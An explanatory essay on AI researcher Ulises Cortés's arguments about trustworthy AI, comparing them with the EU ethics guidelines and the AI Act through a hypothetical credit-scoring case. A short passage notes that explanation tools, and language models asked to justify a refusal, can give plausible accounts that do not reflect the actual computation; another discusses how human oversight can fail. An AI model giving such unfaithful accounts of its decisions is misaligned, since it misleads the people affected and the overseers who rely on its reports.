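# Ulises Cortés on trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act

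## Who is Ulises Cortés, and which European rules does he discuss?

Ulises Cortés, born in Mexico City in 1960, is a professor of artificial intelligence at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona and a researcher at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), Spain's national supercomputing centre. Since at least 2019 he has written and lectured, in English, Spanish and Catalan, on how Europe should make AI trustworthy. His arguments largely concern two European texts. One is a set of voluntary ethics guidelines that an expert group appointed by the European Commission presented in April 2019. The other is the AI Act, a binding EU regulation that came into force in 2024. The EU amended it in July 2026, days before most of it was due to apply.

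### Career and posts

Cortés earned an engineering degree from the Monterrey Institute of Technology in 1982 and a doctorate from the UPC in 1984, according to *Ulises Cortés* (2023), a biography from CCCB, Barcelona's centre of contemporary culture. He has worked at the UPC since 1982. He received tenure in 1988 and became a full professor in 2006, according to his profile at The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. He studies machine learning, how programs acquire knowledge and form concepts, and autonomous agents, which are programs that pursue a goal without step-by-step instruction.

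Much of the practical side of this work has been in wastewater treatment. From 1989 he and his group applied AI to treatment plants, and he later co-founded SISLTECH, which offers control systems for them, and sat on its board from 2011 to 2016. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *El investigador del BSC Ulises Cortés será investido honoris causa* (2023), an announcement of his honorary doctorate from the University of Girona, describes him as a world authority on environmental decision support systems (software that helps people manage facilities such as treatment plants) and also mentions his work on assistive technologies. It lists 70 articles in indexed journals, five books and participation in more than 50 research projects. The university's stated reasons for the honour were his contribution to AI technology and his example of combining different kinds of intelligence. They did not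 include AI ethics, although his sponsor for the degree, Albert Sabater, holds Catalonia's chair in that subject.

It is unclear whether he still runs the BSC's High Performance Artificial Intelligence group, which he began leading in 2017. His title there has been given as "head", "director" and "scientific coordinator". A staff list from late 2024, on the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *High Performance Artificial Intelligence* page, has him as manager of both high-performance AI and relations with Latin America. The newest description, from Medina Cirera (2026) in *ConfIA is born, a network of universities for responsible AI*, calls him a UPC professor, a BSC researcher and the president of ConfIA, a new network of AI research centres at ten Spanish universities.

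Cortés seems to have come to European AI ethics through AI4EU, an EU-funded project to build a shared European platform for AI. According to his lecture slides, *Trustworthy AI* (Cortés, 2019), the project had 82 members in 21 countries, including about 60 leading research institutes, and €3 million to pass on to smaller projects. He coordinated its work on the ethical, legal, socio-economic and cultural aspects of AI, which he calls ELSEC. His main paper on trustworthy AI, written with colleagues, came out of the project.

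Cortés is also a founding member of the UPC's ethics committee and belongs to Catalonia's observatory for AI ethics and Barcelona's advisory council on AI, ethics and digital rights. According to *Ulises Cortes*, a 2024 biography published by TICAL, a Latin American conference of research networks, he took part as an expert from Mexico in the data governance group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body tied to the OECD. The biography also lists him as a member of the executive committee of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence. These positions are academic or advisory and don't give him the power to make or enforce rules.

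An early slide in the 2019 lecture, headed "What I am not", lists a philosopher, an ethicist and a futurist. Cortés draws on decades of practice when he discusses whether a system can be audited, or what a decision-support tool can and cannot do, but he discusses Kant and Mill as an interested engineer who, by his own account, is not a philosopher.

### The ethics guidelines of 2019

The High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), which first met in June 2018, wrote the guidelines. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, later told the European Parliament that 23 of the group's final 50 members came from industry, 17 from universities, and ten from civil society and public bodies (Breton, 2022, *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*). Cortés does not appear to have been a member. His biographies list posts down to the city council level, but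 none mentions the group, and he describes its work from outside in his slides and the AI4EU paper.

The group circulated a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. Its central term is "trustworthy AI", which means AI that is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. A lawful system complies with existing rules, which Cortés lists in his summary as the EU treaties, data protection and product liability law, Council of Europe conventions, national law and the rules of particular sectors such as healthcare. An ethical system respects ethical principles and values, including on matters the law does not address. Robustness covers both technical reliability and the social setting, because a well-meant system can still do harm.

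Beneath the components lie four principles, which the group grounded in fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Cortés's slides put them in shorthand as preserving human agency, doing no harm, being fair and operating transparently. The principles are broad enough that few people would reject them, and they settle little by themselves. The working part of the document is a list of seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises roughly as follows:

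- Human agency and oversight. People should be able to make informed decisions when they use AI, and somebody should be in a position to supervise the system.
- Technical robustness and safety. The system should be accurate, secure and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance. Beyond protecting personal data, an organisation should control the quality of its data and who has access to it.
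- Transparency. The data, the system and the business model should be open to scrutiny. People should know that they are dealing with AI, what it can and cannot do, and why it reached a decision, in terms suited to them.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Developers should avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible to people with disabilities and involve those whom a system affects.
- Societal and environmental well-being. AI should benefit everyone, future generations included, and its makers should weigh its effects on the environment and other living beings.
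- Accountability. Someone should answer for the system and its results, outsiders should be able to audit it, and people whom it harms should have access to redress.

The group added a list of questions to help organisations apply the requirements to their own systems. It tested the list with volunteers from June to December 2019 and issued a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. A company that builds or uses AI is free to ignore the questions, and the guidelines don't require it to change anything if it answers them badly. The one exception is the "lawful" component, because it refers to existing laws that the company must already follow.

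### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed a binding law in April 2021. According to AI Watch, the Commission's own monitoring service for AI, the proposal drew on a subset of the seven requirements. Human oversight, robustness, data quality and information for users reappear in the finished Act as legal duties for sensitive systems. Societal and environmental well-being has no counterpart in the Commission's summary of those duties, so it would be somewhat misleading to describe the Act as the guidelines with fines added.

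The guidelines address AI in general, whereas the Act, formally Regulation 2024/1689, sorts systems into four risk levels based on what people use them for. It leaves most systems unregulated.

The top risk level covers nine practices that the Act bans outright. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases.

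High-risk systems come next. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts or surgical robots. Others are high-risk because of the area they are used in, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams, rates credit, examines visa applications or weighs evidence for the police. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider (the organisation that develops it or has it developed and sells it) must assess and reduce its risks, use good-quality data, keep logs and document the system for the authorities. The provider must also inform the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), provide for human oversight and reach a high level of accuracy and security.

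The third level imposes only disclosure duties, such as telling chatbot users that they are talking to a machine. The fourth, minimal risk, has no specific duties under the Act. The Commission estimates that this level covers the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU, including spam filters and video games.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the large models on which developers build many different products. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable or widely used models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with cyberattacks or loss of human control.

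The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply in stages. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the July 2026 changes.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions; duties on staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
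| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition, on sexual deepfakes made without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The dates in the last two rows have changed. Under the original Act, the duties for sensitive areas would have applied from 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

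Its preamble gives practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. The legislators argued that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification. This argument has some merit, since a duty that no authority is ready to check may protect few people. The legislators also wrote that they wanted to ease compliance without lowering the protection the Act aims at. This is harder to accept for the period of the delay, because the Commission itself justified the Act by saying that earlier laws are insufficient for the particular problems of AI, and people who apply for a job or a loan will have to rely mainly on those laws for sixteen more months.

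Besides changing dates, the Omnibus added the ninth prohibition, gave the Commission's AI Office wider powers over systems built on general-purpose models, and extended some of the lighter rules for small firms to somewhat larger ones. It also softened the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

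The rules that have applied since 2 August 2026 mostly require disclosure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main duties: chatbots must make clear that they are not human, deepfakes must carry a label, and AI-generated content must carry marks that software can detect. Generators on the market before that day had until 2 December to add the marks. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). The AI Office can now also enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which had applied for a year before it gained that power. National authorities enforce the rules for most other systems, and the Commission has acknowledged that this will work only if member states properly appoint and fund those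 authorities.

The postponed part is probably more important for Cortés's concerns. His 2019 slides give the example of a company, "G", that can read a person's financial records and tell whether she is a good candidate for a loan. Credit scoring of that kind is a high-risk use, so the Act's strict duties will not apply to it before December 2027, and some systems may be exempt for longer. A high-risk system lawfully on the market before the deadline falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. By postponing the deadline, the Omnibus also gave companies more time to market systems under this exemption. The exemption is not open-ended for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have until August 2030 to comply.

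## What does Cortés think has gone wrong in the use of AI?

Cortés gives his fullest answer in *Trustworthy AI. The AI4EU approach*, a short conference paper written with Atia Cortés of the BSC and Cristian Barrué of the UPC. He presented it in Mexico City in October 2019, half a year after the expert group released its guidelines, and it appeared in January 2021. The three argue that AI has entered health care, justice, hiring, insurance and warfare in so many forms that regulators cannot predict its effects.

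Cortés and colleagues write that the primary concern is whether AI systems can make good and ethical decisions, "not emergent consciousness" in machines. They have doubts because, in their view, a program that learns from data picks up patterns without the context that gives them meaning, though they assert this without arguing for it.

### The comparison with medicine

The argument starts with medical research. Experiments on people go back at least to 1721, when prisoners at Newgate in London won pardons by agreeing to smallpox inoculation. According to the paper, ethics became an essential part of such research only late in the twentieth century, after notorious abuses in the United States. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, researchers withheld treatment from 399 African Americans with syphilis to observe the long-term effects. At Willowbrook, researchers deliberately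 gave hepatitis to children with developmental disabilities. In 1974 the US created a national commission to protect human subjects. On his 2019 slides, Cortés adds that a 1974 law established institutional review boards, which vet research on people before it begins.

The slides also contain a chronology that suggests a harsher reading. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, dates from 1947, and the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's own research ethics statement, from 1964. The Tuskegee study, one of medicine's worst abuses, continued until 1972, 25 years after the first of these written principles, apparently because nobody had both the power and the will to stop it. Cortés does not draw this lesson on the slides, although it would support the case he makes elsewhere for binding rules.

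### AI's own scandals

Cortés and colleagues think AI has now had its own scandals. They name COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, as well as the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car, Cambridge Analytica and YouTube's recommendations. These cases are very uneven in quality as evidence.

The paper describes a general worry that systems which are black boxes to their users may have unintended biases, but it doesn't work through an example. It takes the COMPAS scandal for granted, yet the only source it cites for the case is a rejoinder by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp to the 2016 press investigation that accused the software of bias against black defendants. The rejoinder doesn't clear COMPAS, since the dispute was largely about which measure of fairness to prefer, but it is an odd choice of reference because it argues against the accusation.

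Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that obtained data on about 87 million Facebook users and used it to aim political advertising at them. Cortés and colleagues write that the company had "inadvertently harvested" the data, though in the same sentence they give political advertising as the purpose and acknowledge that users had not consented. The harvesting was deliberate. The data came from a personality-quiz app that collected information on the people who installed it and on their Facebook friends, and the company wanted it to profile voters. "Inadvertently" is probably a slip in a second language, but it matters for a diagnosis, because better safeguards may prevent an accident, whereas deliberate misuse requires somebody who can punish it.

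The paper's account of the effects is also too hasty. It cites Wikipedia for the claim that the profiles were detailed enough to show which advertisement would best persuade a given person in a given place, but detailed profiles do not prove that anyone was persuaded. It is also unclear why the affair should lead to a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, as Cortés and colleagues say it should. Facebook's users mainly needed control over who received their data, and an explanation of why they saw a particular advertisement would have come too late.

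YouTube is the best of the cases because it includes an explanation of how the harm could arise. The site's algorithm shaped what 1.5 billion people watched. If its only goal is to keep them watching, and nobody supervises the results, it can promote false or dangerous videos because they hold attention. The paper's account of why false news is produced comes from the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow. False news is cheaper to make than accurate news, readers have trouble telling the two apart, and some enjoy stories that confirm what they already believe. The evidence is press reports, including some about promoted clips that called the 2017 Las Vegas shooting a hoax and others about disturbing videos in the YouTube Kids app. They show that such things happened, but not how often, or how much the algorithm contributed compared with viewers' own searches.

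Cortés returned to this subject in *El analfabetismo digital es patente y creciente* (2022), an interview with the Barcelona newspaper La Vanguardia. He said that on social media the best arguments lose to the wittiest remarks, and what is viral passes for truth. He partly blamed the companies for tolerating false identities that bring them traffic. His example was "Váyase, señor González" ("Go, Mr González"), the catchphrase of the Spanish politician José María Aznar. But Aznar used it in the 1990s, before social media existed, so it shows that political debate could be shallow without any algorithm. By Cortés's own account, social media added endless repetition.

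### Where the comparison breaks down

Cortés and colleagues link medicine to AI by observing that researchers have little say in how others apply their results, even if they follow the strictest ethical rules. They write that the problem grows when somebody combines findings in a way that nobody had considered. This seems right, and it is the most useful idea in the paper, but it also weakens the medical comparison.

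A review board protects the people in an experiment. It looks at a plan with a defined beginning and end, and the subjects can refuse to take part. Most people whom AI harms are not in an experiment. They have applied for a job or opened a video app, and the company may change the product again next week. A review board could have approved the academic research behind a recommendation algorithm without objection, because the research itself put hardly anyone at risk. Of the four cases, only the Uber crash fits the comparison well, because the company was testing a car on a public road and the pedestrian it killed had never agreed to take part. Cortés and colleagues don't consider the licensing of medicines, which would be a closer parallel for the other three cases because a regulator asks for evidence before a product goes on sale and can withdraw it afterwards.

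They give three reasons for having ethical norms in research:

- Norms serve the aims of research itself, which are knowledge, truth and the avoidance of error. The paper adds social benefit to these aims.
- Research depends on cooperation between people from different disciplines, cultures and institutions, who need shared standards in order to trust one another. The paper suggests that autonomous AI systems may soon have to be counted among the participants.
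- Norms help the public to hold researchers to account, which in the case of AI also requires that somebody can explain the system.

These are respectable reasons for scientists to follow the principles. Cortés and colleagues say that the same principles apply to citizens, governments and companies that use scientific results, but this does not follow as easily. A company that sells advertising does not pursue truth, and it can cooperate well with its partners while it misleads its users. Only the reason about public accountability readily applies to such a company.

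The paper concludes that ethics has to be a "design problem" as well as a matter of belief. If ethical criticism appears only in academic journals, it reaches few readers, "arguably the wrong ones", and researchers may come to think of ethics as something other people do after the work is finished. For YouTube, designing ethically would presumably mean choosing a different goal for the algorithm before releasing it. This approach works less well against a customer like Cambridge Analytica, which wanted its tools to do what they did. In that case the relevant designer was Facebook, whose platform let an outside app collect data on people who had never installed it.

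### What the law permits

In his 2019 slides, Cortés looks at the same problem from the individual's side. The company "G" from his loan example can also look at the medical records of the same person, "X", to see if X is worth insuring, and can track X's clicks. Cortés then asks what G should do. It might collect the data to improve X's experience online, to make money, or to help a state protect itself in case X is "up to no good". Or it could respect X's privacy and dignity and leave X alone.

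He offers two ways to decide: judging an act by whether it respects duties and persons, which is the Kantian way, or by its consequences, which he associates with Mill. He doesn't choose between them on the slides. The next slide lists conflicting values, such as security and privacy, or accountability and confidentiality, with the remark that "you cannot have it all". This is honest but leaves G with no instructions. It might even suit G, because G could describe nearly any decision as a trade-off between values.

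In his slides on the law, Cortés uses a two-by-two table to sort acts by whether they are legal and whether they are ethical. He gives no examples, but the next slide makes clear that he is worried about acts that are legal but unethical. It quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complains that the present system favours companies that do everything legal to maximise profits, "with little nod to morality". A recommendation algorithm that serves conspiracy theories because they keep people watching would probably count as legal but unethical. The table also has a box for acts that are ethical but illegal, which might include some leaks by whistleblowers. That box is a reminder that moving every ethical judgement into law would have drawbacks too.

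Cortés denies that machines need a separate ethics. He says looking through somebody's computer is ethically no different from looking through their desk drawer, but machines let people act unethically "faster than ever before", or do things that were too difficult by hand. Both claims are plausible, but the second deserves more weight than he gives it. Nobody could have gone through 87 million desk drawers. When an act becomes that easy, safeguards that relied on it being slow and laborious stop working, even if the wrong done to each person is the same as before.

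His closing slides include the line that for humans, and for machines, "knowing ethics is not being ethical", a sensible warning against expecting a course or a code of conduct to solve the problem. But he doesn't think knowledge is useless. In the 2022 interview with La Vanguardia, he said he asks his students every year whether they have read their country's constitution, whether they know the commandments of their religion, and which book on ethics they read last. The usual answers, he said, are no, no and none, and he wondered how one could begin to teach legal and ethical values to somebody over 20. In the slides he appeals to a less demanding motive, telling the audience to care about ethics out of self-interest because unethical acts can ruin a career even when they are legal.

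### The AI4EU observatory

AI4EU's practical response was the Observatory on Society and AI, which researchers in Venice and Barcelona founded in 2019 to inform the public and bring experts together. Teresa Scantamburlo of Ca' Foscari University of Venice and Atia Cortés led it, and Ulises Cortés was one of four colleagues who assisted them, according to their *Ethical Observatory Report* (2021). He helped to check the quality of the observatory's publications and coordinate its working groups.

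The observatory published 119 items in the 21 months to October 2021, of which 37 were directory entries for research centres and networks. Only four items dealt with economics, compared with 94 on society or ethics, although its remit included the socio-economic side of AI. Its working groups did more substantial work. One applied the expert group's assessment list to a Dutch bank's credit scoring for mortgages, and another found about 100 university courses on AI ethics in 19 European countries.

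It also ran two surveys. In the first, in June 2021, a market research company surveyed 4,000 people in eight EU countries, and only around 30% had heard of the ethics guidelines. The second went to experts through social media and AI networks. About half of the 254 respondents finished it, and they were presumably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues. Even so, only 56% said they were familiar with the guidelines, and a fifth of those had used them. If that is typical, just over one expert in ten had used the guidelines two and a half years after their release.

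The observatory's first workshop, held online on 13 November 2020, drew 184 participants, according to the organisers. AI4EU's *Lessons Learnt on Trustworthy AI Made in Europe* lists Ulises Cortés among the invited speakers but doesn't describe his talk. In the closing discussion, participants made the reasonable complaint that there were already plenty of methods for assessing AI systems, and that the assessments themselves needed to become transparent and accountable. Two months earlier, Cortés had organised two panels on European AI strategy with Alberto Bugarín of the University of Santiago de Compostela. The write-up of the panels, *EU challenges for an AI human-centric approach* (Cortés and Foffano, 2020), reports a concern about how to spread European ethical values without regulation.

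Cortés and Scantamburlo acknowledge that the observatory published less than they had hoped, and that most contributions came only because the team had asked for them. The observatory invited seven companies to answer a few questions about responsible innovation, and three replied. Cortés and Scantamburlo partly blame repeated changes to the AI4EU platform, which is fair, but those changes don't explain why four companies ignored a short questionnaire.

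### Generative AI and extreme risks

In a Catalan article for the business publication Món Empresarial, dating from December 2023 or later, Cortés compares large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to the oracle at Delphi. At Delphi a priest had to interpret an obscure poem for the visitor, whereas a chatbot answers almost at once, and its answers look flawless when they are not. The problems he lists are biased or offensive replies, invented facts, leaks of industrial data, theft of intellectual property and disinformation. He attributes the invented facts to a lack of contextual understanding, an explanation similar to the one in the 2019 paper for machine learning in general. He advises readers to distrust both oracles and language models.

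Most of these warnings were common by then and have held up reasonably well, but Cortés's claim that language models create the "illusion" of a machine whose intelligence rivals or exceeds that of humans has not. AIhub, a news site for AI research, reported that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 that he had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the aid of an AI model. "Illusion" is no longer a good word for that kind of ability. The same site warned that month that fluent AI translations can be full of hidden errors, so Cortés's narrower point that a confident answer may be wrong still stands.

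Cortés's slides include "killer robots" in a list of unethical uses, but they don't discuss human extinction or a general loss of control over AI. Neither do the 2019 paper, the 2022 interview, the chatbot article or *Humanismo e inteligencia artificial* (Cortés, 2024), the abstract of a talk on how technology and the humanities might work in harmony. These omissions are not evidence that he considers such risks small. The 2019 paper's remark about consciousness doesn't show whether he does either, because a system could escape human control without being conscious.

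## What does he ask for on transparency, accountability and human oversight?

Cortés's most specific demands are in the 2019 paper, in a table that describes each of the seven requirements in a few sentences. The table mostly condenses the expert group's guidelines. Cortés and his colleagues give more of their own views in the surrounding text, but they state them briefly and rarely argue for them.

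Cortés uses a loan applicant, X, to show what a company can do with one person's data, but neither the paper nor the slides apply the requirements to her. Her case is a good test of them, because being refused a loan can do real damage and the AI Act has rules for credit scoring. Suppose the company G sells a bank a scoring system, the system gives X a low score, and the bank turns her down. Under the Act, G is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

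The Act treats systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, according to *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples. A system that turns income and payment behaviour into a score for a mortgage decision is high-risk. One that only values the house offered as security is not, even though a low valuation could also stop X from getting her mortgage. G's tracking of her clicks would fall into this category if it fed the score, but not if G used it only for marketing.

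Seven articles matter most in her case. The high-risk duties among them apply only from December 2027.

| Article | Who must act | What it would mean for X's loan |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | G | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 13 | G | Tell the bank how accurate the system is, where it fails and how to read its output |
| 14 | G | Design the system so that people can monitor, overrule and stop it |
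| 26 | The bank | Put trained staff in charge, keep logs and tell X that it uses the system on her |
| 27 | The bank | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use |
| 50 | G | If X deals with a chatbot, make clear that it is a machine |
| 86 | The bank | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to X |

### Transparency

In the paper's table, transparency starts with a documented trail from the gathering and labelling of data, through the algorithm, to the decision. The rest of the entry covers disclosure and explanations suited to the listener, and stays close to the guidelines. For X, transparency would mean that G can show which past borrowers it trained the system on and who labelled them good or bad, and that somebody can tell her in plain language why her score was low.

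Cortés and colleagues go further than the guidelines on explainability. The guidelines acknowledge that developers may have to trade it against accuracy, but don't specify which should take priority. Cortés and colleagues want developers to invest in explainability "even though this affects the performance of the system". They also write that explainable AI "is considered the core value" for trustworthy AI. The phrase doesn't make clear who considers it so, but they evidently agree, since they want developers to provide ways of interpreting any machine-learning model, especially deep learning models. In a passage on AI4EU's priorities, which are the project's as much as theirs, they write that people should be able to question and correct the data and reasoning behind a result.

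Asking this of "any" model is too broad, since few people need an interpretable spam filter. The demand is reasonable for loans, but a lender using a less accurate model would turn away more people who would have repaid, or lend to more people who can't, so some of the harm would fall on applicants. The paper doesn't discuss this harm or say how much accuracy to give up for interpretability.

The Act requires less on most of these points. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, G's system must be able to record events that help identify risks and monitor its operation, but the Act prescribes the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification. The Commission's *Article 13* page sets out G's duties to the bank, and nothing in it is addressed to X. G must describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so a system without such features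 might still comply if the bank could interpret the score and use it properly.

The bank would have to tell X that it had used the system, because the European Commission's *Article 26* includes a duty to inform people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Article 50 would not help her much, because it covers systems that interact directly with people, and a scoring model works in the background. Even for chatbots, it makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious, although William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, another law firm's briefing, describes the Commission's reading of that exception as narrow.

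Her own right to an explanation is in the European Commission's *Article 86*. She can ask the bank to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers adverse to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank does not have to explain how G's model arrived at the score. Cortés and colleagues wanted people to be able to make corrections, but the article does not give her that right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right to an explanation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That seems the right aim, but the article's wording does not guarantee it.

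There are two further uncertainties about Article 86:

- It covers a decision "taken by the deployer". The Commission's own examples of credit scoring include an agency that runs the system and passes the scores to a lender. If the agency is the deployer and the lender takes the decision, X may fall between the two. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar gap in data protection law in 2023, when it ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.
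- It is unclear when the right starts. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new deadlines concern Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. X could argue that she already has the right. The bank could answer that the right depends on the system being high-risk, and that the rules for classifying systems are in the postponed part.

A deeper problem is that an explanation can be plausible but false, which no deadline will fix. Many explanation tools fit a simple model to the outputs of a complicated one, then take the reasons from the simple model. Suppose that G's system uses only applicants' addresses and refuses everyone from one district. Of 100 applicants, 50 live there, and 45 of those have low incomes. Only five of the other 50 have low incomes. A simple model that refused everyone on a low income would make the same decision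 as G's system in 90 cases. The bank could then tell X, in good faith, that her income was too low. If she found a better-paid job and reapplied from the same address, the system would refuse her again.

Language models pose a similar problem. If the bank asked one to justify a refusal, the model would generate more text, which might not describe the computation behind the refusal.

Cortés and colleagues don't consider unfaithful explanations. Their call for interpretability techniques could even encourage such explanations, if developers simply add these techniques to their existing deep-learning models. But they are willing to lose some performance, which suggests a good reply, although they don't make it. G could use a model simple enough to read directly, such as a table of points for income and payment history, so there would be no separate explanation to get wrong. For the kind of data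 that lenders hold, the loss of accuracy may be small.

If G insists on a complicated model, the bank can test an explanation by changing one item in X's file at a time. Raising her income would make no difference, but changing her district would reverse the refusal. In February 2025 the Court of Justice moved towards this kind of explanation under data protection law, in an Austrian case where a phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. This ruling may be more useful to X than Article 86, at least where the decision is fully automated.

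### Accountability

Under accountability, the paper's table lists internal, external or independent audits, with evaluation reports that people can obtain. It also lists the reporting of harm, a documented method for making trade-offs between requirements, and redress, especially for vulnerable groups. The guidelines contain all of these, but Cortés and colleagues say more about who should answer for a system. They write that responsibility should lie with people at every level, each of whom has more influence over some requirements than others. They say trust in AI depends on people including AI experts, lawyers, regulators, specialists in other fields, human resources staff, managers, boards and end users.

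The basic idea is right, because blaming the algorithm would excuse G's developers, who chose the data, the manager who chose the score below which the bank refuses loans, and the loan officer who may have signed the letter. But the list is so long that it could also excuse them, since everyone X approaches may be able to refer her to somebody else. Including end users is also odd, since X herself might be considered one. Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare*, warn of this diffusion of responsibility in medicine, especially where human control exists formally but is superficial. Shared responsibility probably works only if an organisation also names one person who must answer for each decision, which the paper does not ask for.

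The Act is more concrete than the paper about what a bank must put in writing. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the bank's assessment must describe how the bank will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what specific harms they risk. It must also cover human oversight and what the bank will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. The bank must send the results to the supervisory authority.

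However, the bank writes this assessment itself, and in similar cases it may rely on an earlier one, including one by G. Article 27 doesn't require the bank to explain trade-offs or show X the result. G's self-assessment is also enough for a credit-scoring system, according to *Credit scoring*, an online compliance example. So a system could reach X without any outsider having examined it. Cortés and colleagues don't strictly insist on an independent audit either, but they want evaluation reports to be available.

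The rules on reporting harm are stricter. Article 26 obliges the bank to suspend the system and inform G and the authority if the bank has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act gives X weaker redress. She can complain to an authority, which may investigate and impose a fine, but her right to an explanation does not oblige the bank to reconsider her application.

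How much even a good auditor can find depends on their access to the system. Suppose G gives an auditor a list of only the incomes and decisions for the same 100 applicants. The system would appear to follow a crude but lawful income rule with a few exceptions, and the auditor might well approve it. If the list also included addresses, the auditor would become suspicious. If the auditor could run the system, a few trials with altered addresses would show whether addresses affected its decisions.

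Cortés and colleagues don't explain how auditors would get that access. On his slides, Cortés lists accountability and confidentiality as conflicting values, without elaborating. Under the guidelines, a company can be auditable without making its intellectual property public. This is reasonable, but it leaves G a good deal of room to decide what an auditor sees.

Legislators have given a better answer than Cortés has. Under the July 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council, the AI Office can order a company to provide access to its system and explain it. The Office can also inspect the company's premises and appoint independent auditors. The main limitation is that these powers cover only systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities would normally still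 oversee a bank's purpose-built scoring model.

The amendments also let national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, request documents through the market surveillance authority. The authority must obtain them from the company if necessary. An equality body could use this power to investigate the refusals in X's district, but consumer groups and university researchers do not have it. Confidentiality is a weak objection to inspection by public bodies, because they can examine a trade secret without publishing it.

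Access still doesn't guarantee a serious audit. Brodersen and colleagues fear that companies will tick boxes to appear compliant. They cite research in which ethical assessments made AI systems more robust and valid, but acknowledge that evidence on long-term performance or public trust in real clinical use is limited. They also write on behalf of the initiative behind Z-Inspection, the assessment method they recommend, which is a reason for some caution about their optimism. The case for audits seems to rest more on the lack of a good alternative than on proof that they work.

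### Human oversight

The paper's most ambitious demands concern human oversight. According to its table, people should be able to intervene at any point in a system's life cycle, with more control where the potential risk to humans is greater. The paper also calls for oversight of decisions "to ensure that there are no ethical, legal or social conflicts", which no overseer could achieve. The guidelines more cautiously state that intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable.

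People could intervene at several points in X's case. Before training begins, somebody at G could object to the use of districts. The bank could demand tests before it buys the system, a loan officer could overrule the score, and a manager could later withdraw the system. The duty on the European Commission's *Article 14* page applies only while the system is in use. The Act covers the earlier stages through other duties, such as risk management and data quality.

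Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the bank to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires the bank to have a person review every refusal. The Act requires a human check in every case only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

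A loan officer who reviewed X's file might not help her, because the officer might simply follow the score. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and Article 14 explicitly requires G to enable overseers to remain aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that awareness is enough, and argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. An officer who has five minutes for each file and must justify every override in writing has good reason to follow the score, even if she knows about automation bias.

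In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that overseers can miss errors, fail to intervene effectively, and introduce errors and biases of their own. Poorly designed oversight can also create an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so. Their framework draws on earlier research in many fields, so it is better evidence that oversight can fail than of how often it does.

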